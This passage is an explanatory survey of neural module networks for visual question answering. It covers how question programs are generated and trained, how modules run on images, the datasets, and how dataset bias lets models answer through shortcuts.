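# Neural module networks for visual question answering: question programs, transparency and dataset bias

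## Visual question answering, integrated models and modular models

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. A neural module network (NMN) is a VQA system that assembles a new network for each question from small reusable parts, whereas most other systems use the same network for every question. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the design in 2015, and most of the experiments that define it date from 2015 to 2023. Its advocates argue that people can inspect how it reaches an answer and that it relies less on accidental regularities in its training data.

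Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set out the open-ended form of the task, in which people may ask anything about an image and the system replies with a word or short phrase. Ten people also answer each question. A system's answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave it, and a third of a mark if only one did. The conventional task has hardly changed since. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Question Answering*, still define it as giving an accurate natural-language answer to a question about an image.

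Some questions about images take much more work to answer than others. "Is this a truck?" needs one fact from the image, but answering "How many objects are to the left of the toaster?" requires finding the toaster, moving to the area left of it, picking out the objects there and counting them. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) gave both examples in the first NMN paper, *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. They concluded that the computation should change with the question, because language puts no limit on how many such steps a speaker can string together, and different steps may need different kinds of processing.

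### How an integrated model answers

An integrated model is a single network that maps an image and a question to an answer without a separate program. First, a convolutional network, usually one already trained to recognize objects, converts the pixels into image features, which consist of one vector (a list of numbers) for each region of the image, encoding what that region shows.

Early systems divided the picture into a uniform grid regardless of its content, so one cell may hold half a dog and a piece of sofa. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, replaced the grid with detected object boxes. Their object detector proposes rectangles that probably contain something, and each rectangle that passes a confidence threshold gets a vector of 2,048 numbers. The detector also predicts a label for each box,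 but they used only the vectors. With these features they won the 2017 VQA Challenge.

Attention is the mechanism that weights the regions by their relevance. Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, give a simple form of it. Take a query vector x, say for the word "apple", and a set of context vectors y₁ to yₘ, say for the boxes. The network computes a matching score aⱼ between x and each yⱼ, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum:

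αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

output = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ

If three boxes score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is then mostly the first box's vector, with a little of the other two mixed in. The weights can be laid over the picture to form an attention map, which shows the regions the network weights most heavily.

LXMERT is a cross-modal encoder, meaning a transformer (a network of stacked attention layers) that processes words and pictures together. It keeps 36 boxes for every image and combines each box's features with its position. In nine self-attention layers, words attend only to words, and in five others, boxes attend only to boxes. Five further layers add cross-attention, in which each word also attends to the boxes and each box to the words. After these layers, the vector for "apple" carries information about the picture, and the vector for a box carries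 information about the question. A special token placed before the question combines both kinds of information in one vector, which a classifier uses to pick the answer.

Tan and Bansal first trained the network on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs. They hid about 15% of the words and 15% of the objects and trained the network to restore them. In one example the hidden word is "carrot", which is hard to guess from the rest of the sentence but easy to guess with the picture. The network also learned to judge whether a sentence belonged to its image, and to answer questions. It then scored 60.3% on GQA, a dataset described below, where people score 89.3%. For that test they trained it only on raw questions and images, without the programs that GQA supplies for every question.

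Since LXMERT appeared in 2019, newer integrated models have often cut the image into small patches instead of using an object detector, as Huynh and colleagues describe, but a single network still produces the answer. Wu, Teney and colleagues made the standing complaint about such end-to-end models in their 2016 survey, *Visual Question Answering*, writing that "little insight is available as to how an output answer arises". They also thought it debatable whether such models reason at all. Attention maps help somewhat, and Tan and Bansal published several from LXMERT, but no layer in LXMERT is specifically assigned to find the table or check that it is white.

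### How a modular model answers

In an NMN some part does have that job. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, give the question "What color is the apple on the white table?" and this program for it:

select: table → filter: white → relate (subject, on): apple → query: color

A program is the list or tree of named steps, with their arguments, that a question is turned into. The generator is the component that reads the question and writes the program. The executor takes the program and the image, runs the one on the other, and returns an answer. For each step it calls a module, which is a small network (or sometimes a fixed function) that performs that step and no other. If everything works as intended, the run goes like this:

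1. The "select" module produces an attention map with high weights on the boxes that contain tables.
2. The "filter" module takes that map and keeps the weight only on white tables.
3. The "relate" module moves the weight to the apple on the table that remains.
4. The "query" module reads the features of the apple's box and outputs a probability for each possible answer, with "red" on top if the apple is red.

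A program's layout specifies which modules are used and how they connect. "What color is the cat on the wooden chair?" has the same layout with different arguments. Some layouts branch into a tree. For "Are the napkin and the cup the same color?", one step finds the napkin, another finds the cup, and a third compares them.

Modules are reusable, so one dog-finding module can be trained on every question that mentions a dog. As Andreas and colleagues observed, "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?".

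Papers use different names for the two components. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) calls them a program generator and an execution engine. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) calls them a parser and an executor, and *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu, 2023) calls them a generator and an executor.

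Unlike an integrated model, the 2015 system uses a program to determine the network's structure before any module runs. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the system cannot recover from a mistake made at that stage.

A modular system can also be built on an integrated model. Aissa and colleagues take a trained LXMERT, remove its answer classifier, freeze the rest, and feed its word and box vectors to their modules. Subramanian and colleagues also build their visual NMN on LXMERT. In a system like Aissa and colleagues', cross-attention mixes the question into every box vector before the first module runs, which makes it harder to tell which part of the system is responsible for an answer.

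### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data without the reasoning the question calls for. For example, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that VQA models of that time overwhelmingly answered "white" to questions that began "what color is", whatever the object. The rule works because of the answer prior, which is how often each answer follows a given type of question in the training data.

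In the first large VQA dataset, some types of question had one answer that was much more common than the others. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A system that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or processing the image, would score 87% on those questions.

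Some of this bias comes from the world, where most tomatoes are red. Some comes from data collection, because the question writers could see the picture and asked about a clock tower only when there was one. Goyal and colleagues explain that balancing the answers over the whole dataset does not remove the bias. The answers to the same question also have to vary, because a dataset can contain as many "no" answers as "yes" answers and still have "yes" as the answer to nearly every question about clocks.

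*CLEVR* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2016) compares such systems to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. An ordinary test will not expose a shortcut if its questions have the same answer frequencies as the training questions. That requires an out-of-distribution test, whose data differ from the training data in a known, deliberate way. Agrawal and colleagues built one by re-dividing existing VQA data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

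Hudson and Manning do not regard all of this as cheating. They argue that an educated guess is legitimate when there is no other information, that people make such guesses too, and that adversarial tests of this kind may unfairly penalize a model for learning true facts about the world. The objection is a good one when the photograph is blurred, but it is weaker when the dog in the picture is plainly black and the system answers "white".

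### The datasets

Five datasets recur in the experiments. They differ most in who wrote the questions and whether they include gold programs (correct programs supplied by the dataset or by annotators).

VQA v1, the dataset for the original 2015 task, has 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and 50,000 clip-art scenes. Crowd workers, who were instructed to stump a "smart robot", wrote three questions for each image. The dataset has no gold programs.

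VQA v2, by Goyal and colleagues, keeps the photographs and the human questions and adds, for most questions, a second similar photograph with a different answer. A system that ignores the image must get at least one of the two wrong. This dataset, too, has no gold programs.

CLEVR has 100,000 computer-rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and almost a million questions that software generated from templates. Every question has a gold program, and every image has a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Running a question's program on the image's scene graph gives the answer.

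GQA has 113,000 real photographs and 22 million questions, which software generated from human-annotated scene graphs. Hudson and Manning cut the questions to 1.7 million to balance the distribution of answers. Every question has a gold program.

*A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced NLVR2, a dataset of 107,292 examples. Each example pairs two web photographs with a human-written sentence that the system must judge true or false. The dataset did not include programs, but Subramanian and colleagues later generated gold programs for about 32,000 examples from step-by-step breakdowns that crowd workers had written.

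Gold programs are easy to obtain when software writes the question, because the software starts from the program. Johnson and colleagues noted in 2017 that they are hard to obtain for questions that people write freely. NMNs have therefore had their fullest supervision on artificial language, and a high score on CLEVR is weak evidence of how the system would handle a question from a person.

### The two claims

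The first claim is that the modular design is easier to inspect. Aissa and colleagues write that NMNs offer "enhanced explainability compared to integrated models". Johnson and colleagues claimed in 2017 that their system gives an interpretable mapping from free-form questions to programs. In 2015, Andreas and colleagues wrote only that their modules can learn to produce "predictable outputs", even in new combinations, and made no explicit claim about transparency.

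A reader can inspect an NMN's program and the outputs of its modules. The program is legible, and anyone can check it against the question. The outputs are harder to trust, because a module's name does not determine its behavior. Andreas and colleagues called the names a notational convenience and explained that nothing in the setup makes the module labeled "cat" a cat recognizer. It has to become one through training on final answers. Subramanian and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that earlier work had assumed that modules learn their intended functions. If the module that should find all dogs returns only the black ones, the program does not accurately describe how the system got its answer.

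The second claim is that modular models rely less on shortcuts. Johnson and colleagues argued in 2017 that models which map inputs directly to outputs often learn biases in the data rather than how to reason, and they proposed explicit programs as a remedy. This might work because a module that receives only a region and the instruction to name its color has less information to guess from than a network that processes the whole question.

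The first NMN, however, combined the module network's prediction with that of an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the question word by word. Andreas and colleagues added the LSTM partly to restore grammatical detail that their parser discarded, and partly to provide an answer prior, so that the system could make reasonable guesses when the image was poor, such as "brown" for the color of a bear.

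Eight years later, Aissa and colleagues still said only that the fixed reasoning steps of an NMN have "the potential to mitigate" certain shortcuts that come from biased data. Their experiments measured accuracy on GQA and did not test this claim.

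## Turning a question into a program

In most systems the generator receives only the question, not the image. For the first NMN, in 2015, Andreas and colleagues wrote rules that convert the output of an existing grammar parser into a layout. Over the next three years researchers replaced the rules with trained networks, and the programs improved a great deal. Ordinary neural network training cannot handle the choice of a program, however, and most systems used gold programs to get around this.

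### Rules applied to a parse

The Stanford Parser converts a sentence into a dependency parse, a tree of grammatical relations such as those between an object and its attributes. It also reduces words to their base forms, so "kites" becomes "kite" and "were" becomes "be". Andreas and colleagues kept only the part of the tree connected to the question word and threw away function words such as "the". What remains is a short expression:

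- "what color is the truck" becomes color(truck)
- "what is standing in the field" becomes what(stand)
- "is there a circle next to a square" becomes is(circle, next-to(square))

The second expression omits the field. This doesn't matter if only one thing in the picture is standing, but it does if a cow is standing in the field and a man is standing on the road.

A word's position in the expression then determines which type of module it becomes. Leaves, the innermost words, become "attend" modules, which produce attention maps. An internal node becomes a "re-attend" module if it has one input and a "combine" module if it has more. The root, which gives the answer, becomes a "measure" module for yes/no questions and a "classify" module for everything else. So color(truck) becomes classify[color](attend[truck]). "Is there a red shape above a circle?" needs five modules: one finds red shapes,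 one finds circles, one shifts the attention to the area above the circles, one intersects that area with the red shapes, and one checks whether anything is left.

On the VQA v1 training questions, these rules produced 66,549 different programs, none with more than four modules. Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses by hand, which is a small sample. The parser had correctly analyzed 80–90% of the questions about a simple property of an object. They gave no figure for complicated questions, whose parses more often included irrelevant words. For example, "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became be(people, likely) instead of is(people, work). A network built from that program has to decide whether the people are "likely", which can't be determined from an image.

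The parser did much worse on longer questions. Johnson and colleagues ran a 2016 version of its code on CLEVR and published the results for ten random questions. For four of them, the parser returned only a default fragment, "what thing". One of the four was "The tiny cube has what color?", which is as simple as the question about the truck but has its question word near the end. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", the parser returned fragments about "purple" and "big" but none about a cylinder. CLEVR was not a fair test, because the code was written for VQA questions, but the results show how closely the rules were tied to one style of question.

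### Choosing among candidate layouts

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, kept the parser but let a trained network choose among several layouts. They called the result a dynamic neural module network. It builds its candidates as follows:

1. Collect the nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases attached directly to the question word or to a form of "be".
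2. Turn each one into a fragment. An ordinary noun or verb becomes a "find" module, a proper noun becomes a "lookup" module, and a prepositional phrase becomes a "relate" module on top of a "find" module.
3. Form subsets of these fragments and join the members of each subset with "and".
4. Put either a "describe" or a "measure" module on top, which gives two candidates for each subset.

The system could also answer questions from a database. For "What cities are in Georgia?" the right structure is and(find[city], relate[in](lookup[Georgia])).

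A small network then scores every candidate z for the question x:

s(z | x) = aᵀ σ(B h(x) + C f(z) + d)

Here h(x) is an LSTM's encoding of the question, f(z) records how many modules of each type the layout has and what their arguments are, σ sets negative numbers to zero, and the network learns a, B, C and d. The system turns the scores into probabilities the same way attention turns scores into weights. Scoring a layout takes much less computation than running it on an image, so the system scores all the candidates but runs only one.

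Accuracy on VQA v1 rose only slightly, from 58.7% with the fixed parser to 59.4%. It rose more, from 35.7% to 42.9%, on a set of 263 geography questions that Andreas and colleagues had extended with yes/no questions. The VQA candidates joined at most two parts, so they differed little. The network also could not select a structure that the parser had not proposed.

### Learning from the answer alone

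Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which works out how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. This works for the modules, which form an ordinary network once the program is fixed, but not for the choice of program. Suppose the generator scores program A highest, and training slightly raises the score of program B. As long as A still scores higher, the answer stays the same and the gradient is zero. When B overtakes A, the answer changes abruptly, so there is no slope there either that could be used to adjust the generator.

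Andreas and colleagues' 2016 system gets around this with REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The generator draws a program at random according to its probabilities, and training maximizes the average reward:

J(θ) = Σ_z p(z | x; θ) r(z)

where θ stands for the generator's parameters and r(z) is the reward from running program z. The reward for a given program does not depend on θ, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

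∇J = E[ r(z) ∇ log p(z | x; θ) ]

The gradient passes only through the log-probability of the program, which is smooth. A sampled program gives an estimate of the average, so there is no need to sum over all possible programs. The 2016 system samples one program per question.

One sample makes for a noisy estimate. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, typically a running average of recent rewards:

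∇J = E[ (r(z) − b) ∇ log p(z | x; θ) ]

Subtracting the baseline, a running average of the rewards, leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities sum to one and the extra term cancels, but it reduces the noise. Suppose a program has probability 0.2, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the running average is 0.4. The program's log-probability rises by 0.8 for each unit its score rises. A right answer then raises the score in proportion to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and a wrong answer lowers it in proportion to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Without the baseline, a wrong answer would leave the score unchanged.

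The reward in the 2016 system is the log-probability that the executor gives to the correct answer. Johnson and colleagues used a reward of 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a running average as the baseline.

### Writing the program as a sequence

In 2017 two groups replaced the parser with a sequence-to-sequence network, the kind then common in machine translation. An encoder LSTM reads the question, and a decoder LSTM writes the program one function at a time. Because a program is a tree, it first has to be flattened into a sequence. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2018) used such a generator for conversations about images in *Visual Coreference Resolution in Visual Dialog using Neural Module Networks*. They explain that predicting a sequence is more tractable than predicting a structure directly.

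Johnson and colleagues used prefix order, in which each function comes before its inputs. With simplified names, "Are there more red things than blue things?" becomes

greater_than, count, red, scene, count, blue, scene

The program needs no brackets because each function takes a fixed number of inputs, so there is only one way to rebuild the tree. "Greater_than" takes two inputs, "count" and "red" take one, and "scene", which stands for the image features, takes none.

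The decoder can still write a sequence that does not form a tree. If some functions lack inputs, the system fills the gaps with "scene", and it discards any functions left over at the end. All of Johnson and colleagues' modules take and return arrays of the same shape, so the repaired program always runs, but it may be nonsense. For example, if the decoder omits the first "scene" from the sequence above, the count of blue things becomes an input to "red", and the repair gives "greater_than" the whole image as its second input. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA* that a small error in a flattened program can drastically change the computation.

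*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) used the opposite order, reverse Polish notation, which puts inputs first, so the layout count(relocate(find())) becomes "find, relocate, count". Its generator picks only the type of module, such as "find", and supplies the argument through attention over the question's words, with separate attention weights for each module, whereas Johnson and colleagues' generator picks "red" from a fixed vocabulary of functions. Kottur and colleagues give the example "What color is the cat sitting next to the dog?", where one "find" must attend to "cat" and the other to "dog".

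These arguments are less clear-cut than names from a list. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a "find" module that should locate a metallic red thing also has weight on the word "right". They suggest that the module used this word to search the left half of the image, since the next step would look to the right of whatever it found. That is sensible, but it means the "find" step was already doing some of the next step's work.

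### Why training from scratch is hard

REINFORCE in principle needs no gold programs, but Johnson and colleagues found joint training difficult, because the generator has to write the right program before the functions mean anything, and the executor has to learn from programs that may not match the question. At the start, even the right program gives a more or less random answer, so it earns no more reward than a wrong one. The module for "red" also appears in programs for questions about blue things, so it has no consistent task to learn. Because many CLEVR questions have a yes/no answer, a wrong program is often rewarded by luck. Programs can also be up to 25 functions long, and the generator is very unlikely to produce a correct long one by chance.

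Hu and colleagues measured how much example programs help training. They wrote rules that convert CLEVR's gold programs into "expert layouts" for their own modules, and trained the system in three ways. It scored 69.0% with REINFORCE from scratch, 78.9% when it learned to imitate the expert layouts while also learning to answer (behavioral cloning), and 83.7% when REINFORCE followed the imitation.

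Training from scratch failed on questions that compare two objects' size, color, material or shape. These questions need a layout with two branches, and the system scored between 49% and 54% on them, about what guessing gives on yes/no questions. After imitation and REINFORCE, it scored between 83% and 93%.

The experts were not perfect either, so a program that differs from the expert's is not always worse. Imitation alone scored 52.5% on color comparisons, and REINFORCE raised this to 82.8%. In one published example, the trained generator inserted an extra "filter" module, which removed attention from an area without objects and corrected the answer.

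REINFORCE can also damage a generator that has already learned something. *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (Vedantam, Desai and colleagues, 2019) tested an adaptation of Johnson and colleagues' method on SHAPES, a small set of yes/no questions about colored shapes that Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2015. With gold programs for 15% of the distinct questions, the generator at first wrote 48% of the programs correctly. After joint training, it wrote none correctly, and 62% of the answers were right, about the same as always giving the more common answer. Vedantam and colleagues attribute this to rewards computed from poorly trained modules, which made the generator's updates noisier.

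### How many gold programs a generator needs

Johnson and colleagues trained their model in three stages. They first trained the generator on a small set of gold programs. They then froze it and trained the executor on the programs it predicted for all the CLEVR questions. Finally, they trained both together with REINFORCE, without gold programs. For the version with all 700,000 gold programs, they trained the generator and executor separately under full supervision.

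| System | Gold programs | All questions | Counting | "Fewer than" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | none | 73.2% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Modular | 9,000 | 88.6% | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| Modular | 18,000 | 95.4% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| Modular | 700,000 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| People | – | 92.6% | 86.7% | 87.0% |

With 18,000 programs, the system scored within 1.5 points of the fully supervised version and beat the crowd workers. CLEVR has about 450,000 different programs and the system had seen at most 4% of them, so it cannot just have memorized them. With 9,000 programs, it still did much better overall than the baseline, an integrated model that used no programs, but it did worse on "fewer than" questions.

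CLEVR's templates probably helped, because a small number of programs could cover every program structure in the dataset, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. When they trained the system on questions with short programs and tested it on questions with long ones, it scored 55.3%, against 64.3% for the baseline. By 2018, MAC, an integrated network that attends to the question and the image over several steps, had surpassed the baseline, scoring 98.9% on CLEVR without gold programs.

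Later work needed far fewer programs. Vedantam and colleagues added a network that reconstructs the question from the program, so that questions without a gold program also help to train the generator. With 1,000 gold programs, their generator wrote about 94% of programs correctly, compared with 63% for their version of Johnson and colleagues' method. Their best run answered 97.7% of the test questions correctly, compared with 75.7% for the earlier method. The figure of 1,000 slightly understates the supervision, because it counts only programs paired with their questions. The system had also learned the general form of programs from all the programs in CLEVR's training set.

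Vani and colleagues reduced the number of gold programs to 100. Their method, iterated learning, comes from a theory in cognitive science about how languages become regular as each generation learns them from limited examples. They train a generator, have it write programs for a sample of questions, and then briefly train a new generator on those programs before repeating the cycle. Because this training is brief, the new generator tends to learn the regular patterns and miss the irregular ones. They use the 100 gold programs throughout, which they found works better than using them only at the start.

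Iterated learning raised accuracy on CLEVR from 91.2% to 96.4% with modules like Johnson and colleagues', but only from 96.0% to 96.4% with another module design. The share of correct programs rose greatly in both cases, so answer accuracy is a poor guide to program quality. The iterated learning paper describes learning with no gold programs at all as "thus far infeasible" in VQA. It also cites earlier findings on SQOOP, a synthetic dataset, where generators found robust tree-shaped layouts only when given a strong initial push toward them.

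### Soft layouts

Another approach is to avoid the discrete choice. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) did this in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*. Their system, Stack-NMN, runs every module at every step and takes a weighted average of the results. A controller network uses the question to give each module a weight at each step, and the weights for a step sum to one. If "find" has a weight of 0.7, "filter" 0.2 and a module that does nothing 0.1, the result of the step is 70% the output of "find", 20% the output of "filter" and 10% the previous state. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the answer, so ordinary gradient descent can train the controller and the modules together.

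Averaging requires all the modules to work on the same kind of memory. Stack-NMN keeps its attention maps in a stack, where the last map to go in is the first to come out. Each module takes the maps it needs off the top and puts its result back. To compare two objects, one "find" adds a map, another "find" adds a second, and "compare" takes both off. This gives the system branching layouts without a tree. The state after each step is the weighted average of the stacks that the modules would have produced:

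A⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Σₘ wₘ⁽ᵗ⁾ Aₘ⁽ᵗ⁾

where Aₘ is the stack after module m has run.

On CLEVR, Stack-NMN scored 96.5% with expert layouts and 93.0% without them. Hu and colleagues' 2017 system fell from 83.7% to 69.0% without expert layouts, and Hu and colleagues report that Johnson and colleagues' system did not converge without them. Soft layouts therefore removed most of the need for expert layouts on this dataset. On the photographs of VQA v2, where the expert layouts came from a grammar parser, they made no difference to Stack-NMN's accuracy (64.0% with them and 64.1% without). Hu and colleagues note that VQA v2 questions depend more on recognizing things than on chains of reasoning.

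After training, the controller put an average of over 98% of the weight on one module at each step, even without expert layouts, so its steps can be read as a program rather than a blend of nine modules. When Hu and colleagues forced it to use only the top module, accuracy without expert layouts fell from 93.0% to 90.0%. The readable program is therefore a close approximation of what the system does, but some answers depend on the small weights it leaves out.

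Most newer systems have returned to discrete programs and have a large language model write them. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) lists as a limitation of NMNs that the layout predictor needs supervised training, often with gold programs. Training on rewards is still in use. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) uses Group Relative Policy Optimization to train a language model that writes a plan and Python code. This method samples several outputs for the same prompt and normalizes their rewards within the group, so it needs no separate network to estimate a baseline (*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The old difficulty with rewards also remains. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) argues that a right-or-wrong reward gives no information about partly correct programs, and adds a reward for the program's logical structure.

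### Reading a program before it runs

When the generator works from the question alone, a reader can check the program without the image and before any module has run. The program should include every object and property in the question, join its branches where the question compares or combines things, and end with a step that gives the right kind of answer, such as a number for "how many". The work-day program and the program with the missing cylinder both fail the first check.

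Other errors are easier to miss. After training only on short programs, Johnson and colleagues' generator received a question about whether the matte blocks in front of a small yellow cylinder outnumbered the red rubber spheres to the left of a large red shiny cylinder. The correct program has 20 functions, but the generator wrote one with 15 that compared the number of blocks with the number of large red shiny cylinders. Every function in it fits something in the question, and the first half is right, but it omits the spheres. The system therefore answered "no" instead of "yes". Further training on long questions, without their gold programs, corrected both the program and the answer.

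For some questions, no correct program exists. For example, "What color is the object with a unique shape?" requires a module that finds unique shapes, which Johnson and colleagues' system lacks. The generator still produces a program. To see how often this mattered, the researchers collected questions about CLEVR images from crowd workers and retrained only the generator on them, using the answers but no gold programs. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 66.6%, compared with 57.6% for the best baseline. The generator learned to connect new words such as "box" to existing modules, but some of its programs only approximated the question, and others had no apparent connection to it.

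Johnson and colleagues checked programs automatically and counted one as correct only if it matched the gold program exactly. A human reader could also accept a different program that does the same thing, so the reported program accuracy may be too low.

A plausible program can also leave out information that the system used. Hu and colleagues' 2017 system reached 96.2% on SHAPES with no expert layouts, but Vedantam and colleagues argue that it had not discovered the right programs. The system's modules receive the question's words through attention, so information can pass from the question to the answer without appearing in the layout. Johnson and colleagues' executor receives only the image and the program, so any information it uses from the question must be in the program.

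## The neural modules and how they run on an image

After the generator has written a program, the executor connects the program's modules and runs them on the image. A module may have to take input from many different modules, so a designer must first decide what kind of data passes between them. The 2015 NMN passed attention maps, which a person can lay over the image and check. A 2017 design was much more accurate, but it passed large blocks of numbers that a person cannot check in this way. A 2018 design returned to attention maps and was more accurate than both.

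### The five modules of 2015

The 2015 system by Andreas and colleagues has five types of module, which convert between three kinds of data: images (in practice, grids of image features), attention maps, and labels (a probability for each possible answer).

| Module | Input | Output | Computation | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | attention map | applies one weight vector at every position | attend[dog] gives high values where there are dogs |
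| re-attend | attention map | attention map | two fully connected layers | re-attend[above] moves the weight upward |
| combine | two attention maps | attention map | merges the maps | combine[and] keeps what both maps pick out |
| classify | image and attention map | label | predicts an answer from the attended region | classify[color] names the color there |
| measure | attention map | label | predicts an answer from the map alone | measure[is] checks whether anything is left |

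The word in square brackets selects an instance of the module type. Attend[dog] and attend[cat] have the same structure, but each has its own weights. The questions in VQA v1 required 1,995 instances, and those in SHAPES only eight. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, points out that a system with separate weights for each concept cannot use what it has learned about dogs to find wolves.

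The values in these attention maps need not add up to one, unlike the attention weights in LXMERT. Two dogs can both get a high value, and a picture without dogs can get low values everywhere. "Measure" depends on this because it has to count objects or check whether they exist without access to the image. "Measure" was also a weak point. On the yes/no questions of VQA v1, the module network on its own scored 69.4%, while an LSTM that read only the question scored 78.2%. Andreas and colleagues blamed overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples, and suggested redesigning "measure".

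The last column of the table describes what the designers hoped each module would do. Only training can make attend[cat] find cats, and combine[and] could just as well learn to compute the union of two maps, or their difference. In 2016 Andreas and colleagues compared their programs to the formulas of formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, but noted that the behavior of the basic functions in their system is unknown. Hu and colleagues named their 2017 modules after their "potential functionality" and did not restrict what the modules learned.

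### A worked example

Take a picture divided into a 3 × 3 grid, like those in SHAPES. It has a red triangle at the top left with a blue circle directly below it, a green square at the top right with a red square directly below it, and a green circle in the middle of the bottom row. The other cells are empty. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the program is

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

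The numbers below are invented, and "above" means in the next cell up. Each entry in the table gives one row of a map, from left to right.

| Row | attend[red] | attend[circle] | re-attend[above] | combine[and] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.81, 0.00, 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.1, 0.0, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Bottom | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

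1. Attend[red] gives high values to the triangle and the red square.
2. Attend[circle] gives high values to the two circles.
3. Re-attend[above] moves every row of the circle map up by one. The top row drops out and the bottom row fills with zeros.
4. Combine[and] multiplies the red map by the shifted map, cell by cell. Only the top left cell is high in both, and its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
5. Measure[is] takes the highest value in the result and turns it into a score for "yes", here 10 × 0.81 − 5 = 3.1, against a fixed score of 0 for "no". The probability of "yes" is then 1 / (1 + e^−3.1), or about 0.96.

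Andreas and colleagues programmed their 2016 "and" module to multiply the maps and their "exists" module to take the maximum. The 2015 modules had to learn such operations. The "re-attend" module can learn the upward shift because it is fully connected, so each cell of its output can depend on any cell of its input.

Now suppose that attend[circle] misses the blue circle and gives it 0.1 instead of 0.9.

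| Row | attend[red] | attend[circle] | re-attend[above] | combine[and] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.9, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.09, 0.00, 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.1, 0.0, 0.8 | **0.1**, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Bottom | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

The highest value in the last map is 0.09, the score for "yes" is −4.1, and the system answers "no" with a probability of about 0.98. A reader can't tell from the answer alone which of the five modules failed, but can trace the error by working backward through the maps. The last map is almost empty, but it is the correct product of its two inputs. The red map matches the picture. The shifted map has no weight above the blue circle, but it is a correct shift of the circle map. The circle map is wrong because it has a value of only 0.1 in the cell with the blue circle.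 The fault is therefore in attend[circle], and the next thing to check is whether it also misses blue circles in other pictures.

A correct answer can also hide a fault. If attend[red] gave 0.9 to every shape, the top left cell would still come out at 0.81 and the answer would still be "yes". A reader could see the fault in the maps, because attend[red] would also mark the green square, but a test that scores only answers would not detect it.

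Andreas and colleagues published what their trained system produced for this question on a SHAPES picture, and the maps look much like the first table. They concluded that training had divided the work among the modules correctly, but one pictured example is weak evidence for a claim about all the modules. The system answered 90.6% of SHAPES questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for always giving the more common answer.

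The grid also makes the upward shift unusually easy. As Berlot-Attwell notes, a module such as re-attend[left] receives only the previous map, not the image or the question. With shapes in fixed cells, it can always move the weight by the same amount. In a photograph, the correct distance depends on how large the objects are and whether something hides them. This problem did not arise in the 2015 system, because its programs for photographs did not use re-attend.

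In 2016 Andreas and colleagues replaced "re-attend" with a module called "relate", which also receives the image. It first averages the image features under the incoming map h:

w̄(h) = Σₖ hₖ wₖ

where wₖ is the feature vector at position k. It then gives every position j a score that depends on the word i, the features at that position, and the average:

scoreⱼ = aᵀ σ(B vᵢ + C wⱼ + D w̄(h) + e)

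Here vᵢ is a vector for the word, σ sets negative numbers to zero, and the other letters are parameters learned in training. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which form a new map. The average contains location information only if the features do, so for CLEVR in 2017, Hu and colleagues added each cell's horizontal and vertical coordinates to its features to help with spatial reasoning. A module for "right of" can then find cells whose horizontal coordinate is larger than the one in the average. Berlot-Attwell points out that Hu and colleagues did not test how much the coordinates contributed.

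### Separate weights and shared weights

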